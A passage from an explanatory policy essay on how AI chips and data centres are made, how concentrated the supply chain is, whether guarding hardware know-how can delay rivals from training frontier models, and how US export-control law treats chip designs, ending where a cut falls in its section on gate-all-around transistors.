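# Secrecy of AI chip designs and data-centre know-how as a means of governing who can train frontier models

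## How AI chips and data centres are made, and what their makers have to know

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model does its task well. This takes so much arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, that ordinary processors would be far too slow. Developers instead use accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia sells the most, under the name GPU (graphics processing unit, after their original use in video games). Google designs its own, the TPU, and the Chinese company Huawei sells a line called Ascend. A frontier model, one at or near the highest capability at a given time, needs tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators working together. The computing power they supply is called compute.

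No single company knows how to do every step of making AI chips and data centres. Nvidia, in California, designs chips but cannot manufacture them. The Taiwanese factories that manufacture them cannot build the machines that print the finest patterns, and the Dutch company that builds those machines does not make chips. Each company holds part of the hardware knowledge needed to design, manufacture, connect and operate accelerators. The companies keep much of this knowledge secret, and the United States restricts the export of some of it, partly to slow rivals' AI development.

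### Designing the chip

Architects begin the design of an accelerator by deciding how many arithmetic units it will have, how much memory to put beside them, how the units will pass data to one another and which number formats they will handle. They have to predict which models developers will want to train a few years later, when the chip reaches customers. Some of their knowledge is recorded in specifications and simulators, and some is judgement about which compromises tend to cause problems.

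In *Business*, the opening chapter of its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia says it designs chips, networking, systems, software and algorithms together. More than half of its engineers work on software, and CUDA, the programming platform that runs on all its GPUs, dates from 2006. A rival with the complete drawings of an Nvidia chip would therefore still lack much of what makes the chip useful.

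Next, engineers write the logic as code, in languages such as Verilog that describe what each circuit does from one clock tick to the next. From here on they depend on design software, usually called EDA, for electronic design automation. A flagship chip holds 50 to 200 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and nobody places those by hand. Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), in *EDA Market Primer*, trace the route from code to factory:

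- Synthesis software translates the code into small standard circuits, which come from a library matched to the foundry, the company that will manufacture the chip.
- Placement and routing software positions those circuits and wires them together, over dozens of rounds that take two or three months.
- Timing and power checks test the design under 20 to 30 or more combinations of voltage, temperature and manufacturing variation.
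- Physical checks compare the drawing with the foundry's design rules, of which there are more than 25,000 at the 3-nanometre generation. (The nanometre figure was once a measurement. Now it is just a label for a generation of manufacturing technology.)

This process produces a layout file, in a format called GDSII, which the designer sends to the foundry. The design files include everything from the logic code to that layout. The whole design process takes 12 to 24 months, and about 65% of that time goes on verification, which means checking that the chip will work before anyone manufactures it. Designers spend this long on verification because faults are expensive to fix later. A set of masks, the stencils from which the foundry prints the chip, costs about $40 million, and a fault found only in finished silicon costs $50–100 million to correct and delays the product by 6 to 12 months.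 A design team's tests and its memory of past bugs are therefore valuable, and the layout file contains neither. Design knowledge consists of the design files, the tests and the reasons behind the design choices.

A chip's layout is a joint product of the designer, the foundry and software vendors. Designers work in the tools of Synopsys or Cadence, the two largest vendors of chip-design software, and follow the design rules for one foundry's process. The foundry supplies these rules in a package called a process design kit, which its engineers and the software vendors start developing together about 24 months before production. Foundries also dictate which checking programs their customers must use. Cloud companies that want a chip of their own can bring in a design house, such as Broadcom's custom-chip group, which holds the software licences on the client's behalf.

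### Manufacturing and packaging

Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung as foundries that produce its wafers. SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, makes Huawei's AI server chips, according to hi-tech.ua's brief trade report *Chipmakers are earning more and more*.

A wafer is a disc of silicon with room for a few dozen large chips, and the foundry builds the circuits on it in layers. Machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project the pattern of one mask onto it and etch away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. The cycle then repeats, for hundreds of steps in total. The finest layers require EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) notes that these machines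 took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. Because that knowledge is built into the machines, a foundry such as TSMC can use them without knowing how to build them.

A foundry needs its own process know-how, the recipes and settings that turn a layout into working chips. A recipe specifies details such as the gas, temperature, pressure and duration for one step on one type of machine. Hundreds of recipes have to work together, because a film that is slightly too thick can spoil the etching several steps later. Foundries judge the result by yield, the share of manufactured chips that work.

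Recipes are files that a thief could copy. But process engineers have to keep making adjustments, because machines drift and two machines of the same model behave slightly differently. Much of their skill at this is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. For example, an engineer might see on a map of a finished wafer that the dead chips form a faint ring near the rim, and suspect a particular etching chamber because she saw a similar ring after a technician changed a part. She can record afterwards which chamber was at fault, but she would find it much harder to write instructions that let a newcomer recognise a pattern nobody has seen yet.

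Chip designers have tacit skill too. Kundojjala and colleagues describe engineers who specialise in debugging on one vendor's emulator, a large machine that imitates a chip before it is made, and they count this among the reasons why customers seldom change vendors. Customers also have long contracts and $50 million of installed equipment, so their loyalty doesn't show how much the tacit skill matters. Where such skill matters, staff are part of what a company has to protect. About 31,000 of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked in research and development at the end of fiscal 2026, and the company reported staff turnover of 3.7% for the year in its annual report.

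A processor alone is not a usable accelerator, because it calculates faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor. HBM is a premium form of DRAM, the working memory of ordinary computers. S&P Global (2026) reports that demand for HBM has grown so fast that memory makers have moved production capacity away from conventional DRAM. Nvidia buys memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron in the United States. These companies have their own process know-how, such as how to thin, stack and bond memory chips without ruining them. Their design work is also getting harder. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, checking an HBM design is now almost as complex as checking a processor.

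Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS, mounts them side by side on a shared base with very fine wiring. Packaging has become an industry of its own. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, puts TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity at 125,000 wafers, compared with a target of 165,000 wafers for its 3-nanometre process.

### Building and running the cluster

Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn) and Wistron assemble and test the finished products, which often leave the factory as whole racks. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors form one liquid-cooled rack, and the links between the GPUs are so fast that software can treat them almost as a single large GPU.

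A training cluster joins thousands of such units. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*, a German article based on Meta's engineering blog, explains how Meta does this at its Prometheus site in Ohio. Direct links join the 72 GPUs of a unit. A network inside each building joins the units, and a further layer, called Backend Aggregation, joins the buildings. Small physical choices matter at every level. In Meta's first version, each group of 72 GPUs filled two racks, which required more cabling and meant operators had to manage the two racks as one object. The next version fits the group into one rack. Meta has trained its Muse Wonder models on the first stage of Prometheus and plans about a million GPUs.

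Training runs are difficult to operate because the accelerators depend on one another. Each works on its share of the model or the data and then waits for results from the rest, so one failing part or congested link can leave thousands of expensive chips idle. To run thousands of accelerators as one machine, operators have to divide and schedule the work, route the traffic, find failing parts quickly, restart from saved copies, keep the power steady and carry off the heat. The knowledge of how to do this, or systems know-how, exists in network plans, scheduling software and operating procedures, and in the experience of teams that have run a big cluster before.

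Colossus 1, the older site of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, combines two generations of Nvidia chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, this mixture made the site inefficient for training the company's Grok models, and Musk rented it to the AI developer Anthropic for running models that were already trained. Meta also connects different chips at Prometheus, so mixing them can evidently work, though Meta's first two versions are much more alike.

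SpaceXAI's newer site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, shows the scale. Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images, permits and company filings, defines one as the peak performance of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. The August estimate in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) is 1.11 million H100-equivalents, 946 megawatts for the computing hardware and a capital cost of $35.8 billion. SpaceXAI's own filing points to at least 440,000 physical chips, so each has about two and a half times the peak performance of an H100. Musk has since said that 550,000 are running there. Workers began clearing land in February 2025, and the first 110,000 chips were running by October of that year.

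Colossus 2 ranks second by power in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November. The largest site is New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic and which can draw about 1,037 megawatts. (The city of San Diego uses about 800 on average.) Epoch AI expects about four in five of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. An owner can split a site among several customers and jobs, as SpaceXAI does at Colossus 2, so the largest single training run may use much less power than the largest site can draw.

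Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from about 100,000 H100-equivalents that September to 1.1 million in mid-2026. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, in China, had about 130,000 in January 2026, when the record was about 470,000.

### Knowledge, goods and models

Buying an accelerator provides compute but teaches the buyer little about how to make another. SpaceXAI needed plenty of systems know-how to build Colossus 2, but it did not need to know how TSMC etches a wafer. Conversely, even a perfect copy of a chip's layout file provides no compute until a foundry manufactures the chip.

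Sastry and colleagues favour compute as a point of control because hardware is tangible, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to withhold. Writers on AI policy often draw this distinction, but knowledge about hardware falls on both sides of it. Design files are as easy to copy as any other files, whereas a lithography machine, which embodies decades of ASML's knowledge, weighs many tonnes and cannot be sent electronically. Process know-how is somewhere in between, because it is held partly in files and partly by people who would have to relocate to take it elsewhere.

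AI companies also guard model weights and training methods, which are easy to confuse with hardware knowledge. Model weights are the finished product of training, and someone who steals them can run the model without having trained it. Training methods are the algorithms, data choices and other techniques that developers use to get a better model from the same compute. Neither contains instructions for making a chip. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes protecting models and algorithms as AI developers' main security goal. Hardware knowledge mainly concerns chip designers, foundries and toolmakers, although a company such as Google, which designs accelerators and trains frontier models on them, has to protect its hardware knowledge as well as its weights and training methods.

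Some hardware knowledge is public. Nvidia relies on trade secrets, non-disclosure agreements and licences to protect its technology, but also on patents, which require it to publish the inventions they cover.

### How few companies hold each step

Market researchers measure concentration in different ways, so their percentages are not directly comparable. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) covers all foundry revenue, including revenue from simple parts for televisions and notebooks. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) separates HBM from other memory. For accelerators, Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* converts shipments into H100-equivalents, which is fairer than counting chips because their computing power varies widely.

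| Step | Leading companies | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | over 85% together | 2025 | Kundojjala and colleagues |
| Accelerators, by compute shipped | Nvidia; Google; Huawei | 65.5%; about 22%; about 3% | last quarter of 2025 | Voronoi |
| EUV machines | ASML | sole maker | 2024 | Sastry and colleagues |
| Foundries, all products | TSMC; Samsung; SMIC | 72.5%; 5.9%; 5.4% | second quarter of 2026 | TrendForce |
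| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix; Samsung; Micron | 50%; 33%; 18% | second quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint Research |

The foundry row probably understates TSMC's position in accelerators. Sastry and colleagues note that in 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the rest. That figure is old, and TSMC has competition at the leading edge. Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre chips to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But those chips were processors for laptops and phones, which are much smaller than accelerators and easier to make in quantity.

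Market share in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can shift quickly among companies that already know how to make it. Samsung's share rose from 15% to 33% in a year, while SK Hynix's fell from 64% to 50%. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, rose from 4% to 10% of the whole DRAM market over the same year, but Counterpoint Research lists no HBM share for it.

Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated, though among different companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned more than any other company, and most of its compute came from chips it designed itself.

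## The argument that guarding hardware knowledge limits who can train frontier models

So few companies know how to carry out each step that keeping their knowledge from everyone else might decide who trains frontier models. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Training a frontier model takes a very large amount of compute.
2. Producing that compute takes hardware knowledge.
3. The holders of hardware knowledge can keep it from others.
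4. Those others have no quick substitute for it.
5. The resulting delay falls on the intended actors and is worth its cost.

Nearly everyone in the debate accepts premises 1 and 2 and argues about the rest. But they mostly argue about chips, and some of what is true of chips isn't true of hardware knowledge.

### Frontier training needs compute, and compute needs know-how

Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010. They also think hardware was the main factor in who could build large language models, because the first groups to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 either had plenty of compute or had large grants from organisations that did. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield estimates that GPT-4 used 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and thinks another jump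 of that size is possible by 2030. The policy analyst Dean Ball doubts that compute governance, or steering AI by controlling or monitoring computing power, can last. But he agrees in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that frontier AI requires frontier compute.

Premise 1, however, applies only to the frontier. Developers keep reducing the compute needed for a given result, and chips keep getting cheaper. Ball expected these trends together to cut the cost of any given capability to about a tenth within roughly a year. An actor content with last year's capabilities can therefore spend much less. Belfield also concedes that his case would weaken if bigger training runs stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to spread training over many scattered sites.

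Premise 2 holds for the world as a whole but not for every developer, because a company such as SpaceXAI can buy its accelerators. Keeping chip designs secret from a developer doesn't stop it from training frontier models as long as someone will sell it chips.

### Chips are easier to withhold than knowledge

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute practical to govern:

- It is detectable. Their example from 2024 was a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s drawing more than 25 megawatts, and the largest site of late 2026 can draw about forty times as much. They concede that an owner could hide a data centre underground, and that finding the building doesn't reveal which models it trains.
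- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else, and a chip that is busy with one job can't do another.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory.
- It comes from very few suppliers.

They then score the inputs to AI development on all four:

| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
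| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Chip design files are much like algorithms, and the tacit skill of process engineers is much like talent. A copied design file fits on a disk, so it is far easier to hide than 100,000 accelerators, which need a building and a power supply. The owner still has the original and may not notice that it was copied. An engineer's move to a rival is easy to see, but it is hard to tell what she remembers of her old employer's process recipes.

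Knowledge is also hard to measure. An inspector can multiply the number of chips by their rated speed and compare the total with a legal limit, but there is no equivalent unit for know-how. A rival might learn nothing useful from a thousand stolen files, yet save a year of work after hearing one remark about why a process step kept failing.

It is less clear whether the holders of know-how can exclude others from it. Sastry and colleagues accept that the owners of data and algorithms can keep them private before publication. After that, control is very difficult. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. They also worry that such restrictions mainly burden people who obey the law. But foundries don't publish their recipes, so process know-how is more like an unpublished algorithm. Its holders can exclude others fairly well until the first serious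 leak, but much less well afterwards. A chip supplier, by contrast, can cut off a customer who has been buying for years. Belfield adds that chips go out of date too quickly for a stockpile to help for long.

Hardware knowledge matches compute only in how concentrated it is, because largely the same companies supply both. Belfield compares these companies with the makers of nuclear equipment. Each item that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. That leaves few places to guard, though carelessness at any one of them is enough for a theft.

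### How long secrecy can delay someone

Guarding hardware knowledge can permanently keep an actor from getting enough compute to train frontier models, delay the actor, or raise its costs without delaying it. People who disagree about whether secrecy works sometimes have different effects in mind.

The delay, *D*, can be written as a formula:

*D* = min(time to reinvent, hire or steal, license, buy chips, rent chips) − time if everything were open

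Each time runs from today until the actor has enough compute for a frontier training run. The last term is how long the actor would need if nobody withheld knowledge or chips. The formula uses "min", the smallest of the times in the brackets, because an actor in a hurry will take the fastest route.

In an example with invented numbers, a rich company that starts with no accelerators would need 12 years to reinvent the technology, 7 to build on what it learns by hiring or stealing, 5 with a licence and teaching from an existing chipmaker, 2 to buy and install chips, or 1 to rent them. If everything were open, the company would rent, so the last term is 1.

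| Routes still available | Fastest route | Delay *D* |
|---|---|---|
| All five | Rent, 1 year | 0 years |
| All except renting | Buy, 2 years | 1 year |
| License, hire or steal, reinvent | License, 5 years | 4 years |
| Hire or steal, reinvent | Hire or steal, 7 years | 6 years |
| Reinvent only | Reinvent, 12 years | 11 years |

If chipmakers improve their security so that hiring or stealing takes 10 years instead of 7, the delay rises from 6 years to 9, but only if the company can't rent, buy or license. If chip sales are banned but smuggling gets the company enough chips in 3 years, the delay is 2 years however well anyone guards the designs. Premise 4 is therefore a claim about the fastest remaining route, so evidence that reinvention is slow can't establish it.

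The formula leaves out two important factors. Companies combine routes, for instance by hiring experienced engineers and buying whatever machines they can, and this may be faster than any single route. The compute used in frontier training runs also grows. If it kept doubling every six months, a frontier run six years later would use 4,096 times as much. A company that can't expand that fast never catches up, so a long enough delay excludes it from frontier training.

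Higher costs mostly stop actors who are short of money, and frontier training is already too expensive for them. Belfield argues that no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise the hundreds of billions of dollars that he expects frontier data centres to need by 2030. That leaves very large companies and governments as the actors secrecy might still stop, but they can also best afford to reinvent the guarded technology, hire people who know it or steal it.

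### The Bucy report

The argument for giving control of knowledge priority over control of products is fifty years old. In the 1970s the US Department of Defense asked a task force led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, which exports did most to help the Soviet Union and its allies catch up. Gordon Moore of Intel sat on the semiconductor panel. The resulting study, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), became known as the Bucy report.

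Four panels, on airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, separately concluded that detailed knowledge of how to design and manufacture things raises a country's capability, and that buying the finished products provides little of that knowledge. The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology. Complete factories, licences with extensive teaching and joint ventures ranked near the top because the supplier teaches the recipient, often for years. Product sales, sales literature and trade exhibitions ranked near the bottom. A bare patent licence also ranked low, since it gives permission to make something without explaining how. The panels also found that taking a product apart rarely reveals current manufacturing methods.

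Bucy's group therefore wanted strict controls on exports of design and manufacturing know-how, products that came with extensive technical instruction, and what it called keystone equipment. A keystone machine is the one special tool that completes an otherwise ordinary production line. In return, the task force would have let most ordinary products be exported with little scrutiny. The best-known case involving keystone equipment came to light a decade later. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts how Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke the Western allies' export rules by selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which made quieter submarine propellers possible.

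The task force put know-how first because a government can't take knowledge back after releasing it, and because the recipient can build further advances on it. But it did not expect secrecy to last. It described a technological lead as extremely perishable, since a follower gains both from its own work and from the general spread of knowledge. Controls would gain the most time where the leader had made a jump that the follower could not soon match through small improvements.

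The task force based these conclusions mainly on its members' experience, and the members admitted that their ranking was arbitrary. Many were executives at companies that stood to gain from freer product sales. One finding, though, was unflattering to their own industries. In three of the four, including semiconductors, commercial secrecy had failed to keep know-how from foreign buyers because some companies sold what their competitors regarded as secret, either for cash or for exclusive access to a state-controlled market. Jet engines were the exception, which the task force attributed to the very small number of suppliers, long development times and heavy investment, though it knew of a recent lapse even there. Leading-edge chipmaking today has all three features, so premise 3 is more plausible for it than for the semiconductor industry of 1976.

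The report is a weaker guide to selling accelerators. Bucy's task force wanted officials to judge a product by what it enables the buyer to do. It worried about other countries acquiring a computer industry, and buying an American computer in 1976 did not give a country one. But a developer that buys 100,000 accelerators gets what it needs to train a model. By the task force's test, then, chips may need controlling as much as the knowledge behind them.

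Congress endorsed the report's recommendations in the Export Administration Act of 1979, according to Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (1991). The Reagan administration tightened controls on technology, as the report had urged, but also widened those on finished products. The National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* reports that in 1987 the product list still ran to 128 pages and 240 entries, and that nobody had ever completely overhauled it.

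A government that wants to guard critical know-how has to keep track of what is critical, and the US government failed to do so. Bucy's group had also asked the Department of Defense to identify the key elements of each important technology. The department compiled a Militarily Critical Technologies List, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Defense Technologies* (2006) that such lists rarely informed export decisions. GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013) found that the list was out of date and too broad, that its funding had fallen from $4 million to about $1.5 million, and that updates had stopped. Officials were consulting their own networks of experts instead.

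### Advocates and sceptics today

Today's advocates of hardware control have different goals and therefore different "intended actors" in mind, which matters for premise 5. Some want to keep the United States ahead of China. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, pairs export controls that restrict China's supply of compute with American investment and partnerships that widen the gap. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told a congressional hearing in May 2025 that access to advanced chips was America's biggest advantage. She said the controls were a huge success, "or at least had the signs" of one, despite imperfect enforcement, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025).

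Belfield proposes using access to chips as an incentive for safety. Countries would have to meet agreed safeguards before they could import the most advanced chips, an arrangement he models on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, go further and want the ability to halt frontier development everywhere, partly through controls on specialised chips. For them, a delay that held up Chinese developers while American ones continued would fall well short of the aim. They also call for more research into whether compute governance is viable and how long a country would need to produce its own AI chips.

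None of these proposals rests mainly on secrecy about hardware. In her written testimony, which CSET published, Toner describes protecting trade secrets as a critical national security interest. But she means the secrets of companies that build frontier models, and she thinks the government should also be able to see what those companies are building.

Sceptics mostly attack premises 4 and 5. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025) that the controls speed up the progress they are meant to slow, because cutting off American suppliers gives Chinese chipmakers a stronger reason to replace them and a bigger market. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* accepts the security case for denying China the best chips, but warns that denial can't replace industrial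 and research policy at home.

Ball objects that controls reward a rival for building a complete chip industry of its own. In 2025 he thought they had worked reasonably well and blunted China's ability to sustain a frontier AI ecosystem, but they also seemed to have made China redouble its investment in chip design and manufacturing. He regards a separate Chinese chip supply as inevitable, and thinks that once it exists the United States can no longer use compute as a foreign-policy tool. He adds that smuggling and legal workarounds pushed Washington, within about two years, from restricting a narrow range of products to trying to regulate large clusters around the world. The controls also didn't prevent China's DeepSeek from training strong models. Ball notes that leading supporters of the controls promise less than total denial. They hope to deny rivals the economy-wide benefits of using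 AI, which take much more compute than training one model.

In the formula, Ball's point means that the time to reinvent isn't fixed. Suppose a ban on chips and know-how prompts a national programme that cuts it from 12 years to 6. The hypothetical company's delay is then 5 years at most. Open sales would mean no delay at all, but once the programme succeeds, the new suppliers can sell to anyone, which ends the delay for their customers too. Selling chips gives up the delay now and may keep the rival dependent for longer. Which policy is better depends on how much of China's effort the controls caused, and neither Ball nor ITIF shows how fast that effort would have gone without them. CSIS points out that it already had deep subsidies.

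Belfield agrees that controls encourage smuggling and domestic production, but in 2024 he judged Chinese self-sufficiency to be years if not decades away. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei can't match Nvidia and that AI chips differ from the industries China already dominates. If they are right, Chinese chipmaking could still undermine the controls, but only slowly.

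Ball still supports export controls. In *Export Control Loopholes* (2025), his testimony to a House subcommittee that November, he called for tighter limits on chipmaking machines. China depended on immersion lithography machines, the generation before EUV, for all its advanced AI chips and high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch government still allowed some sales for making older kinds of chip. Japan's Tokyo Electron could also sell tools equivalent to those American companies were barred from selling, so American firms lost business while China got the equipment anyway. Ball's proposal resembles Bucy's case for controlling keystone equipment. It also fits his earlier worry about a rival building its own industry, because if that is the danger, the most useful controls are those that slow the rival's progress in building one.

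It is hard to tell whether such controls are worth their cost, even for the Cold War, when officials and economists tried to put numbers on it. Wallerstein and Snyder cite an estimate that export controls cost the US economy about $9.3 billion in 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported Defense Department studies estimating that the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year if it could get the technology it was being denied, and that the United States would have to spend an extra $7.3–14.6 billion on defence to keep up. The cost falls inside the range for the benefit, so these estimates don't show which was larger. They also cover controls on goods and know-how together, so they can't show what guarding the know-how alone was worth.

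## How export-control law treats chip designs and know-how

American export law puts accelerators and the knowledge behind them on the same list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, keeps the list under the Export Administration Regulations and gives each entry a code. In 3A090, the entry for accelerators, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for finished goods. A D in place of the A means software, and an E means technology, which in export law is the information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

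An accelerator falls under 3A090 if its total processing performance (TPP) is high enough. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains TPP as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, times the number of bits in each. An Nvidia H100 can do about 495 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The threshold for the strictest part of the entry, 3A090.a, is 4,800, or lower for chips that pack their computing power into a small area.

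Entry 3E001 covers the technology for developing or producing these accelerators, but only information that is peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. This excludes a textbook chapter on multiplying matrices. A document explaining how a particular accelerator keeps its arithmetic units supplied with data probably qualifies, and layout files and production recipes can too.

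Systems know-how fits the list less well. The list has entries for computers that contain accelerators and for the technology behind those computers, but none for a data centre as a whole. BIS partly fills the gap with end-use rules, which depend on what the recipient will do with an item. The October 2022 rules introduced such restrictions for supercomputers (Mondaq, *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). An American network engineer who knowingly sends plans for a large enough cluster in China may therefore need a licence even if no entry on the list describes the plans.

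### Where the information may go

Paragraph (a)(6) of section 742.6 sets out which destinations require a licence, and for most of 2025 and 2026 its wording didn't match what BIS enforced. In late 2023 BIS required licences for accelerators and the related technology going to China and some 40 other countries, and for accelerators going to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the fastest chips into section 742.6 and made it worldwide, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new parts (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

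The regulations still contained the Diffusion Rule's wording in June 2026. The official online text, eCFR's *Regional stability*, still required a licence to send the fastest accelerators, or the 3E001 technology for them, to any country. It also still included a quota of computing power for each of the less favoured countries and a control on model weights. Exporters wondered whether the older limits on Chinese-owned companies had lapsed along with the Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained in guidance that they had not, because they predated it.

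BIS ended this state of affairs on 19 November 2026. Its interim rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and removes the worldwide requirement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it restores the earlier requirements by country group and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks chips sent there are likely to be diverted. The licences cover related software and technology as well as chips. (The rule's main subject is renting computing power from abroad.)

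Under the June 2026 text, officials treated applications to export know-how more strictly than applications to export some chips. They judged an application to sell China a chip with a TPP below 21,000 case by case, provided its memory speed was also under a limit. This concession covered only physical goods, and applications to send China the technology behind the same chip faced a presumption of denial. A Chinese company could therefore hope for a licence to buy an Nvidia H200 but had little hope of one to receive its design. Bucy's task force had recommended in 1976 that know-how be controlled more strictly than products.

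### One document in Shanghai and in California

Export law can also control information that never leaves the country. If a company in the United States shows controlled technology to a foreign national, the law can treat this as an export, called a "deemed export", to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. Discussing the technology or letting someone look at a drawing is enough. The rule doesn't apply to green card holders, because the regulations treat lawful permanent residents like citizens.

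BIS has exempted the know-how behind accelerators, high-bandwidth memory and a good deal of chipmaking equipment from this control. Paragraph (a)(6)(iv) provides that the licence requirements in the paragraphs before it do not apply to deemed exports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) goes through the November rule's changes and mentions none to this exemption, so the exemption probably still stands.

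Suppose an American company has a 40-page document on the memory system of its next accelerator, and the document falls under 3E001. An engineer in the company's California office is a Chinese citizen on a work visa.

| What happens to the document | Licence needed under § 742.6(a)(6)? |
|---|---|
| A colleague emails it to the company's Shanghai office | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| The engineer reads it at her desk in California | No |
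| She opens it on her laptop while visiting Shanghai | Yes |
| She moves back to China and explains it to a new employer | Yes, but the authorities may never find out |

Sending the email is a crime if the sender knows that it needs a licence and wilfully sends it without one, even though the recipient works for the same company. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison. The engineer in California may still lawfully study every page, and she could probably reconstruct the important ones.

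Other controls can still apply to her. If she also works for an organisation on the Entity List, the US list of organisations to which controlled items may not go without a licence, showing her the document could amount to supplying that organisation. The exclusion also covers only the requirements in paragraph (a)(6), so a licence may be needed if the document contains technology from another entry. One such entry may be 3E002, an older one that covers the know-how behind processor cores that do many calculations at once. It carries national-security controls, which do apply to deemed exports, and chip companies have long had to get licences under it for Chinese staff. But 3E002 leaves out technology that 3E001 already controls, so whether it covers a document about an accelerator depends on how the company's lawyers classify the contents, perhaps page by page. I know of no other licence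 requirement that applies if the document contains only 3E001 technology for an accelerator and the reader has no link to a listed organisation.

The case for the exclusion is that American chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD employ many engineers from China. A licence requirement would force these companies to keep those engineers off their most important projects, wait months for permission, or lose them. Some would return to China, which would gain experienced designers and whatever they had already learned. An engineer who settles in California also transfers nothing to China by reading a document there. BIS showed similar caution over a related set of rules in 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), it said it wanted to address its security concerns without making it too hard for Americans to work for companies from the United States and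 close allies.

The Bucy report's point that a government can't take knowledge back is an argument against the exclusion. By the time an engineer decides to leave, she has had the document for years, and the licence requirement on her next conversation is nearly impossible to enforce. It is also odd to presume denial of a licence to email the document to a supervised company office in Shanghai while imposing no check on a reader who could join a Chinese competitor next month, especially if people carry know-how better than files do.

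Restoring the licence requirement would be a crude remedy, though. It would treat engineers differently by nationality, which is a poor predictor of who will leave or steal. An American citizen would need no licence to read the same document. Employers who turned away Chinese applicants to avoid the paperwork could also break the law against hiring discrimination.

### Stricter rules for the newest transistors

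The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls the technology for developing or producing chips that use gate-all-around transistors, under entry 3E905. In these transistors the gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel on all sides, so less current leaks when the transistor is off. Chipmakers are adopting this design in place of the older fin-shaped transistor at around the 2-nanometre generation.

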